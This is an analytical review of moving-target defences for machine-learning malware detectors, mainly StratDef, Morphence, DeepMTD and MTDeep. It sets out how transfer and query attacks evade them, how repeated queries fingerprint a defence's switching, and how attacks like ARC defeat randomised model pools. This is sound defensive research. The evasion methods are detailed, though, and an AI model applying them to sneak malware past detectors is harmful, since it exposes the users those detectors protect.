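and StratDef's best configuration changes models between 0.2 and 0.3. For this purpose α is a sensible quantity, because it determines how much clean accuracy the defender should give up for robustness. The attacks themselves are no more sophisticated on one side of the threshold than on the other.

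Suppose an attacker submits one carefully altered app among a thousand queries. If the tree answers, overall accuracy drops by less than 0.04 percentage points compared with a day without attacks, so a defender who watched only overall accuracy would see nothing unusual. But the app's chance of getting through is the same as at α = 1, which is 47.4% if it resembles the strong attacker's examples. An attacker who floods the detector with crude examples produces a high attack intensity but may get none of them through.

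Accuracy at high intensities can also overstate the performance of a detector that raises too many alarms. At α = 1 the test set contains no benign programs, so a detector that labelled everything as malware would score 100%. At α = 0 it would score 50%, because the ordinary samples are half malware and half benign. Its average over the eleven intensities would be 75%, higher than StratDef's 72.7% on DREBIN. StratDef's best configuration flagged only about 5% to 10% of benign apps, depending on the intensity. Average accuracy would not reveal this difference, so the false positive rates that Rashid and Such also report are very important.

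Balancing the classes makes models easier to compare, but the resulting accuracy, even at α = 0, is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary traffic. In the full DREBIN collection, only about 4% of the apps are malicious. If the forest's 5% false positive rate held for all 123,453 benign apps, the forest would raise about 6,200 false alarms, more than the number of malicious apps in the collection.

StratDef's default threat level is the strong attacker at α = 1, which taken literally means that the service has no legitimate users. In practice, this setting makes the defence prioritise robustness over clean accuracy. That is a defensible precaution if an undetected attack would do serious harm, but it can be the wrong choice for ordinary traffic. Rashid and Such also give this default as their reason for focusing on the strong attacker when comparing StratDef with other defences.

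### Knowledge and effort

The share of queries that are adversarial is not a usual measure for describing an attacker. NIST's framework covers the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge, the stage of the system's life cycle and the type of attack, according to the summary in *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a paper on detecting malware in computer memory. In StratDef's main test, attackers' knowledge barely varies. Every profile includes access to the training data and the features, which an insider or someone with leaked data might have, but not to the constituent models.

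This assumption is more generous than one in which the attacker sees only the detector's answers. Rashid and Such chose it to follow earlier work on attackers with limited knowledge. The "strong" label means less than it suggests, because all the examples come from attacks on undefended substitutes. The strong profile receives the groups of examples that did best against the defender's selected models. The experimenters had to know those models to sort the examples, so the strong attacker benefits from some hindsight. However, it never computes an attack on the adversarially trained tree that handles almost every query at the peak.

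A pool-aware attacker could do so. They could also submit the strong profile's examples unchanged, and would use something else only if it worked better. StratDef's 52.6% is therefore best read as an upper limit on its accuracy against an attacker who knew the candidate pool and had the same freedom to alter programs. The experiment does not show how far below that limit the true figure lies.

StratDef's threat levels do not measure the effort an attacker puts into each input, such as the computation used, the starting points tried or the queries made while searching for a change that works. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) varies this effort directly. One of its attacks, projected gradient descent, alters an input in repeated small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's error. The evaluation allows 20 steps per input, four times as many as the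 defender used in training, to make the test harder than the training. Adding steps does not change α, because each altered program still counts as one adversarial query. In StratDef's test, the examples are created before any attacker profile receives them, so a strong attacker has not worked longer on a given program than a weak one.

Because these quantities are separate, the peak result should be described as accuracy on the most productive groups of pre-made examples, from an attacker who knows the training data but not the models, when nobody else is using the detector. It is not the highest possible threat, because an attacker could know more and put more effort into each program.

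### The defender trains on the attacker's examples

The second limit of the test is that the defender may have seen the examples used to evaluate it. Rashid and Such say the attacker and the defender generated adversarial examples independently. But they also say the defender developed its strategies using the datasets built for each attacker, which were also used to evaluate every defence. The examples for adversarial training came from the same datasets, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention holding any back for a final test.

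The defender therefore benefits in several ways. Some candidate models were trained on examples from the attacker's stock. The defender chooses which models enter the defence using scores from the attacker's test sets, and the evasion rates in the game's matrix come from the same attacks. When StratDef faces the strong attacker at α = 0.7, it uses a strategy prepared for that attacker at that intensity.

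Some of the resulting advantage is probably small. If the test set at α = 1 was about as large as DREBIN's ordinary test set of 2,224 samples, the 111 examples in the tree's training data could make up at most 5% of it. Choosing the best of about thirty candidate models on the same data also introduces some luck, but chance typically changes accuracy measured on a set that size by only about one point. Neither effect would raise a useless defence's score to 52.6%.

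StratDef's familiarity with the attack methods is harder to dismiss. Two examples can differ in detail and still exploit the same weakness, especially if the same method produced both from similar malware, so training on one can help a model recognise the other. The test shows how StratDef performs against attacks it has prepared for. It provides much less evidence about how StratDef would perform against a new method, even one that requires the attacker to know no more. This affects the comparison with other defences less, because the adversarially trained single models had the same advantage in training. However, only StratDef could also adjust its choice of model to each test set.

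*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* separates preparation from testing more strictly by evaluating each detector on programs from the month after the ones used to adapt it. This mainly accounts for changes in ordinary software and malware over time, but it also prevents a detector from being tested on the programs used to adapt it.

More recent results suggest that it matters whether the attacker responds after the defender has retrained. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for three malware families with attacks based on reinforcement learning, which finds successful alterations by trial and error. Standard classifiers and those with basic adversarial retraining often remained vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%. Training the detector against an attacker that kept responding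 to it reduced the rates to between 0% and 1.89%. The study covered only three families, however, and a different kind of attack might do better against the improved detector. The decision tree behind StratDef's peak result on DREBIN had only basic adversarial retraining, and the attacks it faced were computed on undefended models that stayed the same after the tree was retrained.

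## What do tests with attackers who know little show?

An attacker can do a lot of damage to a model-switching defence without knowing that it switches. The main evidence comes from the 2023 evaluation by Rashid and Such, who ran the same attacks against DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep, StratDef and three defences that never change models. Their black-box attacker sees only the label the defence returns for each query, and has a rough idea of the kinds of features a malware detector uses. Their grey-box attacker has the defender's training data and knows how common each feature is in benign programs. Neither attacker knows which models the defence contains, or even that it switches between them.

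### Seven defences and three datasets

Besides DREBIN and SLEIPNIR, Rashid and Such used apps dated 2017 and 2018 from AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps. They counted an app as malicious if at least four of the antivirus engines on the VirusTotal scanning service flagged it, and as benign if none did. They discarded apps flagged by one to three engines and kept 15,778 of each class. On each dataset, the attacks started from about 230 malicious programs held back from training.

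| Defence | Set-up in the comparison |
|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 20 altered copies of one neural network, which vote |
| Morphence | 4 models made from one base model, 3 of them adversarially trained |
| MTDeep | 5 neural networks, with probabilities calculated for α = 1 |
| StratDef | "Variety" models and the game-based strategy, for the strong attacker at α = 1 |
| Majority voting | The same models as StratDef |
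| Veto voting | The same models as StratDef |
| Hardened network | One neural network, adversarially trained with examples equal to 25% of its training data |

All four switching defences classified at least 90% of ordinary test programs correctly, so none of them starts from a hopeless position.

The two voting defences are useful controls because they use StratDef's models without its switching. The comparison with the hardened network is less informative about StratDef. In the original DREBIN experiments, this configuration of StratDef got the same score at the highest threat level as a single adversarially trained decision tree. The 2023 comparison does not include such a tree on its own, so if StratDef does well, the reason could be a good tree rather than the switching.

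### How the attacks work

The transfer attack uses four substitute models: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The black-box attacker trains them on the defence's answers to at most about 1,500 queries. The grey-box attacker trains them on the defender's data and needs no queries at this stage. Each attacker then uses five published methods to compute adversarial examples on the substitutes, following the usual rules on preserving function.

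Before sending an example to the defence, Rashid and Such checked that it fooled at least 75% of the substitutes, or three of the four. They also ran the attack with a threshold of 25%, which an example meets by fooling just the substitute it was made for, and compared both versions with older attacks that use one or several neural networks as substitutes.

The query attack changes a malicious program's feature list to resemble those of benign programs. The black-box version chooses the changes at random, while the grey-box version starts with the features most common in benign programs. Each attempt ends when the defence classifies the program as benign, or when the attacker reaches a set limit of at most 500 queries or has nothing left to change.

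### What the percentages count

For the transfer attack, Rashid and Such define the evasion rate as

$$\text{evasion rate}=\frac{\text{examples that evade the defence}}{\text{examples that evade the substitute models}}.$$

The denominator leaves out every example that failed on the substitutes, so the rate is not the share of malware that an attacker can get past the defence. A stricter check can raise the rate while fewer examples get through. Suppose 1,000 examples fool their own substitutes and 500 of them also fool the defence, a rate of 50%. If only 400 pass the stricter check and 380 of those fool the defence, the rate is 95%, but 120 fewer examples get through. The stricter attack is still better for an attacker who can risk only a few failed submissions.

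This definition can't apply to the query attack, which has no substitutes. The query attack's rates are presumably the share of starting malware programs (229 for DREBIN, 230 for SLEIPNIR and 234 for AndroZoo) for which it found a version that the defence accepted. The published averages for the grey-box query attack cover all seven defences and all query limits, including very low ones, so an attacker with the full 500 queries will usually do better than the average.

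The table shows the average evasion rate in per cent, followed by the highest rate against any defence. For the black-box transfer attack, the average also includes the older and weaker attack methods.

| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer | 56 / 96.3 | 12.9 / 42.3 | 50.3 / 96.1 |
| Black-box query | 72 / 99 | 69 / 91 | 90.3 / 100 |
| Grey-box query | 84.6 / 99 | 91 / 94 | 79.6 / 100 |
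| Grey-box, reused changes | 20 / 77 | 4.7 / 21 | 3.3 / 14.1 |

The last row covers universal perturbations. They did much less damage than changes tailored to each program, and they succeeded most often against DeepMTD and MTDeep.

### Results of the transfer attack

On the two Android datasets, the black-box transfer attack with the 75% check evaded most of the defences at least 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for the older methods. On SLEIPNIR, where attackers can only add features, its peak evasion rate was 42.3%, compared with about 10% for the older methods. The average evasion rate on SLEIPNIR across all the transfer methods was about 1% against Morphence and zero against veto voting.

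StratDef resisted this attack better than most other defences. On AndroZoo, less than 1% of the examples evaded it, and on DREBIN, StratDef and veto voting were the two most robust defences. Most of the others did no better than the hardened network, a single model that never changes.

StratDef may have succeeded partly because it was familiar with the attacks. Rashid and Such had used eleven attack methods to prepare StratDef in their original paper, including all five in the transfer attack, and the substitutes belonged to the same four families. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the hardened network trained on many more examples from these methods and still resisted the attacks poorly.

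Rashid and Such also varied how many labelled programs the black-box attacker could use to train the substitutes. With only two, the evasion rate was about 40% on DREBIN and AndroZoo. It rose above 90% as the number of programs grew, then levelled off. On AndroZoo, a little over 100 programs were enough for a rate above 80% against every switching defence except StratDef.

An attacker can't learn much about a defence from two of its answers, so much of the transfer in the test with two programs must come from weaknesses shared by malware detectors trained on this kind of data. Hiding the models doesn't protect against attacks that exploit a shared weakness, and switching between models helps only if some of them lack it.

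### Why the training data sometimes helped less

In the transfer attack, the grey-box attacker's training data helped against the weaker defences. On SLEIPNIR, evasion rates against these defences rose above 95%, more than twice the black-box peak. But the same attack never evaded StratDef on that dataset, and fewer than ten examples in total evaded majority voting. Evasion rates across the switching defences reached 55% or more on DREBIN and mostly 80% or more on AndroZoo, much the same pattern as without the data. Rashid and Such found that the training data was less useful than it might seem against the defences that behaved less statically.

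They offer two explanations. First, the black-box attacker's substitutes learn from the defence's answers, including its mistakes. If the defence labels a malicious program benign, the substitutes learn to do the same, and the attack can exploit that error. Substitutes trained on the original data learn the correct label instead. Second, these substitutes imitate a detector that could have been trained on that data, which may differ a good deal from the combination of models the defender uses.

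The other explanation is overfitting. The grey-box substitutes train on far more programs and may pick up peculiarities of the training set that the defence doesn't share. Rashid and Such tested this by giving the attacker only part of the data. On SLEIPNIR, the attack worked best with a quarter of the data and got worse with more, as expected from overfitting. On DREBIN, the evasion rate fell as the share rose from 25% to 75%, but rose again when the attacker had all the data, which overfitting alone doesn't explain. The two attackers also submitted different examples, so some of the gap between them may come from which examples passed the check.

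### Results of the query attack

The query attack is simpler but was more effective. On DREBIN, its black-box version had an average evasion rate of 72%, and most defences failed after fewer than 100 queries on average. StratDef and veto voting did much better, with evasion rates of about 20% each. If the 72% average weights all seven defences equally, the other five averaged about 93%.

StratDef's advantage did not carry over to AndroZoo. The query attack's evasion rate there averaged 90.3% across the seven defences, so its rate against StratDef must have been at least 32%, even if it always evaded the other six. The transfer attack evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time, and both attackers saw only StratDef's answers. A test with the transfer attack alone would have made StratDef look almost impossible to evade on these apps.

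The contrast is sharper for the grey-box attacker on SLEIPNIR. This attacker never evaded StratDef by transfer, but achieved an average of 91% by querying, with a peak of 94%. By the same arithmetic, every defence, including StratDef, must have averaged at least 73%. That is hard to reconcile with Rashid and Such's statement that veto voting still offered some robustness on this dataset, so the 91% may not be a simple average. Their general conclusion that the grey-box query attack can evade both Morphence and StratDef well doesn't depend on how the average was calculated.

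Knowing which features are common in benign programs usually made the attack faster. The average number of queries fell by 44% on SLEIPNIR, and fewer than 80 queries were enough against most defences on DREBIN. Rashid and Such report that the average evasion rate rose by about 20%, but their figures vary by dataset. The rate rose by 12.6 points on DREBIN and 22 points on SLEIPNIR, but fell by 10.7 points on AndroZoo. On Android, the black-box attack can add and remove features, while the grey-box attack only adds them. This might explain the fall on AndroZoo, but the rate rose on DREBIN despite the same difference.

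Morphence resisted attackers with few queries slightly better than the other switching defences did. Defences that behaved statically did worst, with grey-box evasion rates above 90%.

These attacks change feature lists, and an attacker would still have to build a working program to match each list. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes a black-box attack that modifies the apps themselves. At each step, a learning agent chooses whether to submit the current version of a malicious app or modify it further. The paper also criticises earlier attacks for testing at a single point in time, even though both software and detectors keep changing. Rashid and Such divided their programs between training and testing at random, so their results have this limitation too. A high evasion rate in their tests shows that the classifiers are weak, but it doesn't measure the proportion of working malware that would get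 past a deployed product.

### The cost in false alarms

Veto voting was one of the hardest defences to evade, because an adversarial example has to fool all its models together. The drawback is that veto voting also collects every model's false alarms. If $f_i$ is the false positive rate of model $i$, then

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; f_{\text{veto}} \;\le\; \sum_i f_i .$$

Five models that each flag 5% of benign programs would give veto voting a false positive rate between 5% and 25%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. In the original StratDef experiments, Rashid and Such measured rates as high as 25% on DREBIN.

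For the 2023 comparison, Rashid and Such sent each defence more than 1,000 queries at attack intensities from 0.1 to 0.9, using the examples from the grey-box transfer attack. Veto voting and Morphence had good accuracy, especially on SLEIPNIR, but raised more false alarms at every intensity. StratDef balanced accuracy and false alarms better. Ranking defences by evasion rate alone would therefore favour some that raise too many false alarms for many users.

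An example evades veto voting only if it fools every model in the set. StratDef uses the same models, so such an example also evades StratDef, whichever model the defence draws. When both defences face the same examples, veto voting's evasion rate is therefore a lower limit for StratDef's. Veto voting's low rates show that these attacks seldom produced an input that fooled all the models, but the attackers didn't know which models they had to fool.

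### StratDef's earlier black-box test

The original StratDef paper reports more favourable results. Rashid and Such describe a black-box attacker who queries the defence with equal numbers of benign and malicious programs, trains one neural network on the answers, and attacks that network with four published methods. Against StratDef in its default setting, the evasion rate on DREBIN was 19% at worst and about 16% on average, lower than for the other defences in the test. On SLEIPNIR it was below 1%, compared with more than 25% for an adversarially trained decision tree.

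That attack was weaker than the later ones. It used only one substitute model, a neural network, whereas StratDef's game-based strategies on DREBIN rely mostly on decision trees and random forests. The attacker also did not check whether an example fooled other kinds of model before submitting it. In the 2023 evaluation, the grey-box attack with four substitutes and the 75% check had a success rate of at least 55% against every switching defence on DREBIN, but that attacker also had the training data, and the rate was calculated over a more selective set of examples.

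The earlier test also left out query attacks, which Rashid and Such acknowledged as a threat at the time because StratDef cannot detect an attack under way. The figure of less than 1% on SLEIPNIR therefore comes from one transfer method, and it is weak evidence about black-box attackers in general, who can choose the method that works best.

The SLEIPNIR comparison provides some evidence in StratDef's favour that the DREBIN accuracy scores did not. The hardened tree alone was far easier to evade than StratDef, so combining models, or choosing better ones, made a difference there. But random forests also resisted evasion well on SLEIPNIR in the paper's other tests, so a defender might have gained the same benefit by deploying a forest alone.

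### What repeated queries give away

An attacker who starts out knowing little about a defence can learn more. Rashid and Such submitted the same inputs to each defence 100 times and checked whether the answers changed. Voting necessarily gave constant answers. DeepMTD and MTDeep also gave mostly constant answers, although their designers built them to switch models. StratDef's answers to the same input varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR.

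The defences stayed static for different reasons. MTDeep's solver produced only pure strategies on the malware data, so one of its five networks answered every query. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, so a steady stream of test queries may have kept it from replacing its old ones. An attacker could deliberately send a similar stream to prevent replacement.

The high evasion rates against these two defences therefore mainly measure attacks on a single neural network and on a fixed vote among similar networks. They show that the designs can fail to switch models in practice, but not how well DeepMTD or MTDeep would do if the switching worked.

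A hundred identical answers don't prove that a defence is static, either. Take the StratDef strategy that sends 68 of every 69 queries to the same tree. Even for an input on which its two models disagree, the chance of seeing no change in 100 attempts is

$$\left(\frac{68}{69}\right)^{100}\approx 0.23 .$$

The attacker would miss the switching almost a quarter of the time with one such input, but hardly ever with several. The repeat evasion rate separately measures how often an evasive input keeps working when the attacker resubmits it.

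To find Morphence's query budget, the number of queries after which it replaces its models, Rashid and Such submitted one input 10,000 times. The label changed after about 3,000 queries and changed back at about 5,000, then changed again at about 7,000 and back at about 8,000. The last two changes were about 1,000 queries apart, so Morphence must replace its models at least that often. It may do so more often, since new models can give an input the same label as the old ones. Rashid and Such suggest confirming the estimate with another input.

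The measurement was made on a system that nobody else was using. On a busy service, other people's queries would also count towards the budget, and the attacker would find it harder to tell when the next change was due, although Morphence's waiting times give some indication of how busy it is. But most attacks on these datasets succeeded within 150 queries on average, so if the budget is close to 1,000, an attacker can often finish before the models change, even without knowing the budget.

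From this kind of fingerprinting, an attacker learns how a defence behaves and sometimes one of its settings, but not which models it uses. These attackers therefore still know much less than one who knows the candidate pool.

### Recommendations and later work

In their 2023 evaluation, Rashid and Such still regard moving-target defences as promising, and they make five recommendations to designers based on their results. They advise designers to avoid defences that behave statically and to use models from different families, not just different neural networks. Changes should not depend only on what users do, as in Morphence. Designers should assume that settings will leak. They should also combine a switching defence with something that can recognise an attack in progress, such as a detector that looks for suspicious patterns across a series of queries.

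The last of these follows most directly from the evidence, because the query attack depends on a long series of related queries and none of the four switching defences checks for one. The advice on diversity has weaker support. Rashid and Such credit the better results of StratDef and Morphence to more movement and to models beyond neural networks. This explanation fits StratDef, but Morphence makes all its models from one base model. StratDef also differs from MTDeep in its training, model selection and strategy, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of mixing model families.

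In a revised version of the paper, Rashid and Such keep the same evasion figures but now also advise designers to test whether a defence really moves once it is in use, as well as warning against static defences. They add that robustness did not correlate strongly with the number of models. DeepMTD had 20 and did badly, while Morphence did better with four. Four defences are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that adding near-copies of one network does not guarantee robustness.

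The review *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews, 2026) distinguishes "Naive MTD", which cycles between fixed models, from "Full MTD", which refreshes its models while running, and calls the second more effective. By that definition, StratDef is naive MTD, while DeepMTD and Morphence are full MTD. The 2023 results don't support such a simple ranking, since StratDef was among the hardest to evade by transfer and DeepMTD was among the easiest. The advantage of refreshing models depends on the system actually producing new ones that don't share the old ones' weaknesses.

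*MTDroid* (2024), a newer moving-target detector for Android malware, was not part of the comparison. In intrusion detection, *SAGE* (2025) reports no known earlier work on dynamic defences for machine-learning detectors under adversarial attack. The malware results are a reason to include query attacks in tests there from the start, because the same defence can look very strong against transferred examples and much weaker against an attacker who repeatedly queries it.

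## How well can an attacker do who knows the candidate models?

An attacker who has the candidate models can search for one change to an input that fools as many of them as possible, giving most weight to the models that answer most often. Switching then helps the defender only where no single change fools them all. Rashid and Such did not give their attackers the models, so the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and from tests on image classifiers. In those tests, several randomised pools of models were weaker than a single hardened model.

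### Reasons to assume a leak

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence that draws from a fixed pool of models should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything except which model is drawn. Song and colleagues point out that an attacker can extract a model from a software release or a purchased product. A defender whose models leak has to train new ones, which takes longer than replacing a leaked password.

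Some candidate models are already public, and a defender who builds a pool from them has in effect published the pool. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, assembled 190 image classifiers from public collections, 92 of them hardened against attack.

Some researchers consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the candidate models. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, argue that only an insider could know everything about a deployed system, and that organisations worry mainly about outsiders. Fenaux and colleagues also call white-box attacks unrealistic against most systems, because companies guard their model parameters. These objections concern how often a defender will meet such an attacker. Even if such attackers are rare, the test is useful because any robustness measured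 this way doesn't depend on keeping the candidate models secret.

### Five things an attacker can learn

Between knowing nothing about the models and knowing which one will answer, there are several steps:

| The attacker also knows | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| That the defence switches | Preferring changes that fool several substitute models |
| The candidate pool | Computing changes on the real models instead of substitutes |
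| The active pool | Ignoring candidates that never answer |
| The switching strategy | Giving most weight to the models that answer most often |
| The model drawn for this query | Attacking that model as if the others did not exist |

Attackers do not have to go through these steps in order. Fingerprinting, for example, can reveal that a defence rarely switches, but not which models it uses. In StratDef, the strategy varies with the threat level, so an attacker who has the whole table of probabilities would still have to work out which column is in use.

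An attacker can know the candidate models in two ways, and testers have to specify which one they assume. An attacker who knows each model's type and training data can train copies, but these may differ from the originals in ways that affect the attack. If the attacker has the trained models themselves, they can check which of them a modified input fools.

An attacker may also know how a defence works and still fail to exploit that knowledge. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. In one scenario the attackers knew the range of sizes but not the random choice made for each image, which puts them on the fourth step, and their iterative attacks had almost no effect. The designers dismissed an attack optimised over the whole distribution of random choices as "computationally impossible".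 In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such an attack, assuming no more knowledge than in that scenario, and bypassed the defence.

### One change for the whole pool

For a given input, let $S$ be the set of changes the attacker may make and $p_i$ the probability that model $i$ answers. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[\delta\text{ fools model }i].$$

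The sum is the probability that one submission evades the defence. How well the defender can do depends on which sets of models a single change can fool. Suppose there are three models and only three permitted changes. Change A fools model 1, change B fools models 2 and 3, and change C fools models 1 and 3.

| Strategy (models 1, 2, 3) | Change A | Change B | Change C | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
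| Model 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Best (½, ½, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

No defender strategy can hold the attacker's chance of success below ½. Changes A and B between them cover every model, so their chances of success add up to 1 and at least one of them must reach ½. To keep both at ½, the defender must use model 1 exactly half the time. Change C then forces the defender to drop model 3, since sending it any queries would raise C's chance of success above ½. Model 3 is no easier to fool than the others when used alone, but its weaknesses overlap with those of both other models.

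The example also shows how much an attacker gains from the last two steps of knowledge, learning the probabilities and learning the draw. If the defender had chosen the probabilities badly, say 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, an attacker who assumed uniform switching would rate B and C equally, even though B would succeed 80% of the time and C only 40%. Learning the probabilities would therefore help the attacker. Under the defender's best strategy, all three changes succeed equally often, so the defender could publish the probabilities without helping the attacker. Learning the draw would still raise the attacker's success rate from ½ to 1, because each model has a change that fools it.

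If a fourth change fooled all three models, no switching strategy would help, and the defender would have to modify the models or add one that resists that change.

StratDef's nearly pure strategies have a similar weakness. On DREBIN, a single decision tree classifies 68 of every 69 queries, so any change that fools that tree evades the defence with a probability of at least 98.6%, even if it fools no other model in the pool.

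### What secrecy is worth

A good strategy can be public, but secrecy may still have value. Fenaux and colleagues set out to measure that value when attackers know very little. Their defender chooses between an ordinary and a hardened image classifier. Their attacker has no access to the target and chooses whether to compute the attack on an ordinary or a hardened substitute. They tested nine transfer attacks and 181 models that worked with all nine.

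Attackers did better when the substitute matched the target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, hardened models misclassified 12.3% of images without any attack. One method raised this to 15.7% with ordinary substitutes, and to 29.5% with a hardened one. The same method gave the following error rates, in per cent, on ImageNet:

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
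|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who reveals the choice of model should use the hardened one. The attacker will then target that model, and the error rate will be 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can reduce the error rate to 36.07% by using the ordinary model 21.5% of the time. Revealing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

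The comparison is narrower than the word "transparency" suggests, because the open defender has to commit to one kind of model. A defender who announced the probabilities (21.5% and 78.5%) but kept each draw secret would still have an error rate of 36.07%, whichever substitute the attacker used. So the gap comes from revealing which kind of model is in use, not from revealing the strategy. It also excludes any effect of revealing the models themselves, because these attackers learn only whether the target is hardened. The result supports keeping each draw secret, but it gives no reason to rely on keeping the pool secret.

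### When a mixture beats its best member

Let $\eta_i$ be the share of inputs on which at least one permitted change fools model $i$, so that the model's robust accuracy is $1-\eta_i$. For any one input,

$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[\delta\text{ fools }i]\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[\delta\text{ fools }i].$$

On the right, the attacker may use a different change for each model. On the left, one change has to serve for all of them, which can only make the attack less successful. Averaging over inputs gives

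$$\eta(p)\le\sum_i p_i\,\eta_i ,$$

so the mixture's robust accuracy is at least the weighted average of its members' robust accuracies. It follows that a mixture can't be less robust than its weakest member. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this without assuming anything about how the models work. They also show that deterministic ensembles which average their members' scores have no such guarantee.

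A defence that switches among models can outperform its best single model only if the attacker has to sacrifice some success against one model to gain success against another. StratDef's main test used ready-made examples, so the attacker never had to do this.

For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag found the exact condition. Let $q$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but has no single change that fools both. A mixture beats the better of the two models if and only if

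$$q>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

The best strategy is then to use each model half the time, which gives

$$\eta=\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q).$$

Otherwise the defender should use the better model alone. For example, if an attacker can fool each of two models on 50% of inputs and $q=20\%$, switching between them equally lowers the attacker's success rate to 40%. If the second model were vulnerable on 75% of inputs instead, the difference of 25 points would exceed $q$, and sending any queries to that model would make the defence worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large $q$ is hard to achieve in practice because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models.

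For larger pools they give a limit that no strategy can beat. With the models ordered from most to least robust,

$$\eta(p)\;\ge\;\min_k\frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

Adding a second model therefore never improves on using the first alone if the second is more than twice as vulnerable. For pools of three, they prove that one of ten strategies is always optimal: using a single model, splitting the queries equally between two, splitting them equally among all three, or giving one model half and the other two a quarter each.

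MTDeep's published strategy, which uses its three digit-recognition networks 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5% of the time, is not among the ten because its game makes the attacker choose one of three attacks and use it on every image. An attacker who has the networks can pick the best attack for each image, which fools the defence at least as often as using any one attack throughout. The 71% fooling rate in the solution to MTDeep's game is therefore a lower limit on what a pool-aware attacker could achieve with the same three attacks. Image changes computed on several networks together could raise the rate further.

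### How an attack on the average can miss

These formulas assume that the attacker finds the best change. A tester who uses a weaker search will overestimate robustness, and the most obvious way to attack a pool of neural networks is one such search.

Gradient attacks such as projected gradient descent change an input to increase a network's loss, a smooth measure of how wrong its answer is. To attack a randomised pool, the tester usually averages the loss over the models, weighting each by its probability of being chosen. The tester can compute this average exactly for a handful of models, but the change that increases it most may not be the one that most increases the probability of evasion.

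In a simple example, an input has two features and an attacker may move it a distance of 1 in any direction. Model 1 changes its answer if the first feature moves by 0.9, and model 2 does so if the second feature moves by 0.9. Each model answers half the queries. Moving the input by 1 along either axis changes one model's answer, so the attack succeeds half the time. But the average loss is highest for a diagonal move, so an attack that maximises it shifts each feature by only about 0.71. Both models become less certain without changing their answers, and the tester wrongly reports that the input is safe.

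Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that, for linear classifiers, the averaged attack can fail to find a successful change when one exists. Their alternative, ARC, goes through the members one at a time and evaluates each change by the pool's actual expected accuracy. If the members are all linear classifiers and all classify the original input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find a change that fools at least one of them whenever such a change exists. It doesn't always find the most damaging change, and for neural networks it relies on approximations.

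They tested both attacks on pools of two networks built by boosted adversarial training, in which the second network learns from adversarial examples made for the first. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, for attackers who may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 (4 for ImageNet):

| Dataset | Single hardened network | Pool, averaged attack | Pool, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
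| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| Street-view house numbers | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The pool appears considerably more robust than a single hardened network when tested with the averaged attack, but it is less robust on every dataset when tested with ARC. The pools sent about 90% of queries to the hardened first network, but the best strategy under ARC was to send every query to that network.

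Searching harder with the averaged attack did not help the attacker. On the CIFAR-10 pool, robust accuracy was 63.0% with ten random restarts, slightly higher than without them. With restarts, the attack found input changes that had a higher average loss but caused fewer misclassifications.

A second experiment bears on the claim that diverse models protect each other. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks trained with DVERGE, a published method meant to give networks different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images altered to fool another network, which is impressive diversity by the usual transfer test. With the three answering equally often, robust accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC. If no change could fool more than one network, the pool would have kept about two-thirds of its accuracy. At 14.9%, the average altered image fooled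 about two and a half of the three networks. The transfer test, which uses attacks computed on one network at a time, had shown almost no sign of these shared weaknesses.

### Pools that contain decision trees

ARC needs differentiable models, whose output changes smoothly with the input. A decision tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so it gives ARC no gradient to follow. A test that took gradients only from the neural networks in StratDef's pool would leave out the trees and forests that answer most of the queries on DREBIN.

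The definition of the attacker's aim and the limits above still apply to trees, but the search has to change. A tester needs a method that uses the models' verdicts or the structure of the trees, follows the rules on which features may change, and scores each candidate change by the weighted share of models it fools. For one small tree, the tester may be able to check every path to a "benign" verdict. Forests combine so many trees that a search will usually be incomplete, and an incomplete search that finds no successful change doesn't prove that none exists.

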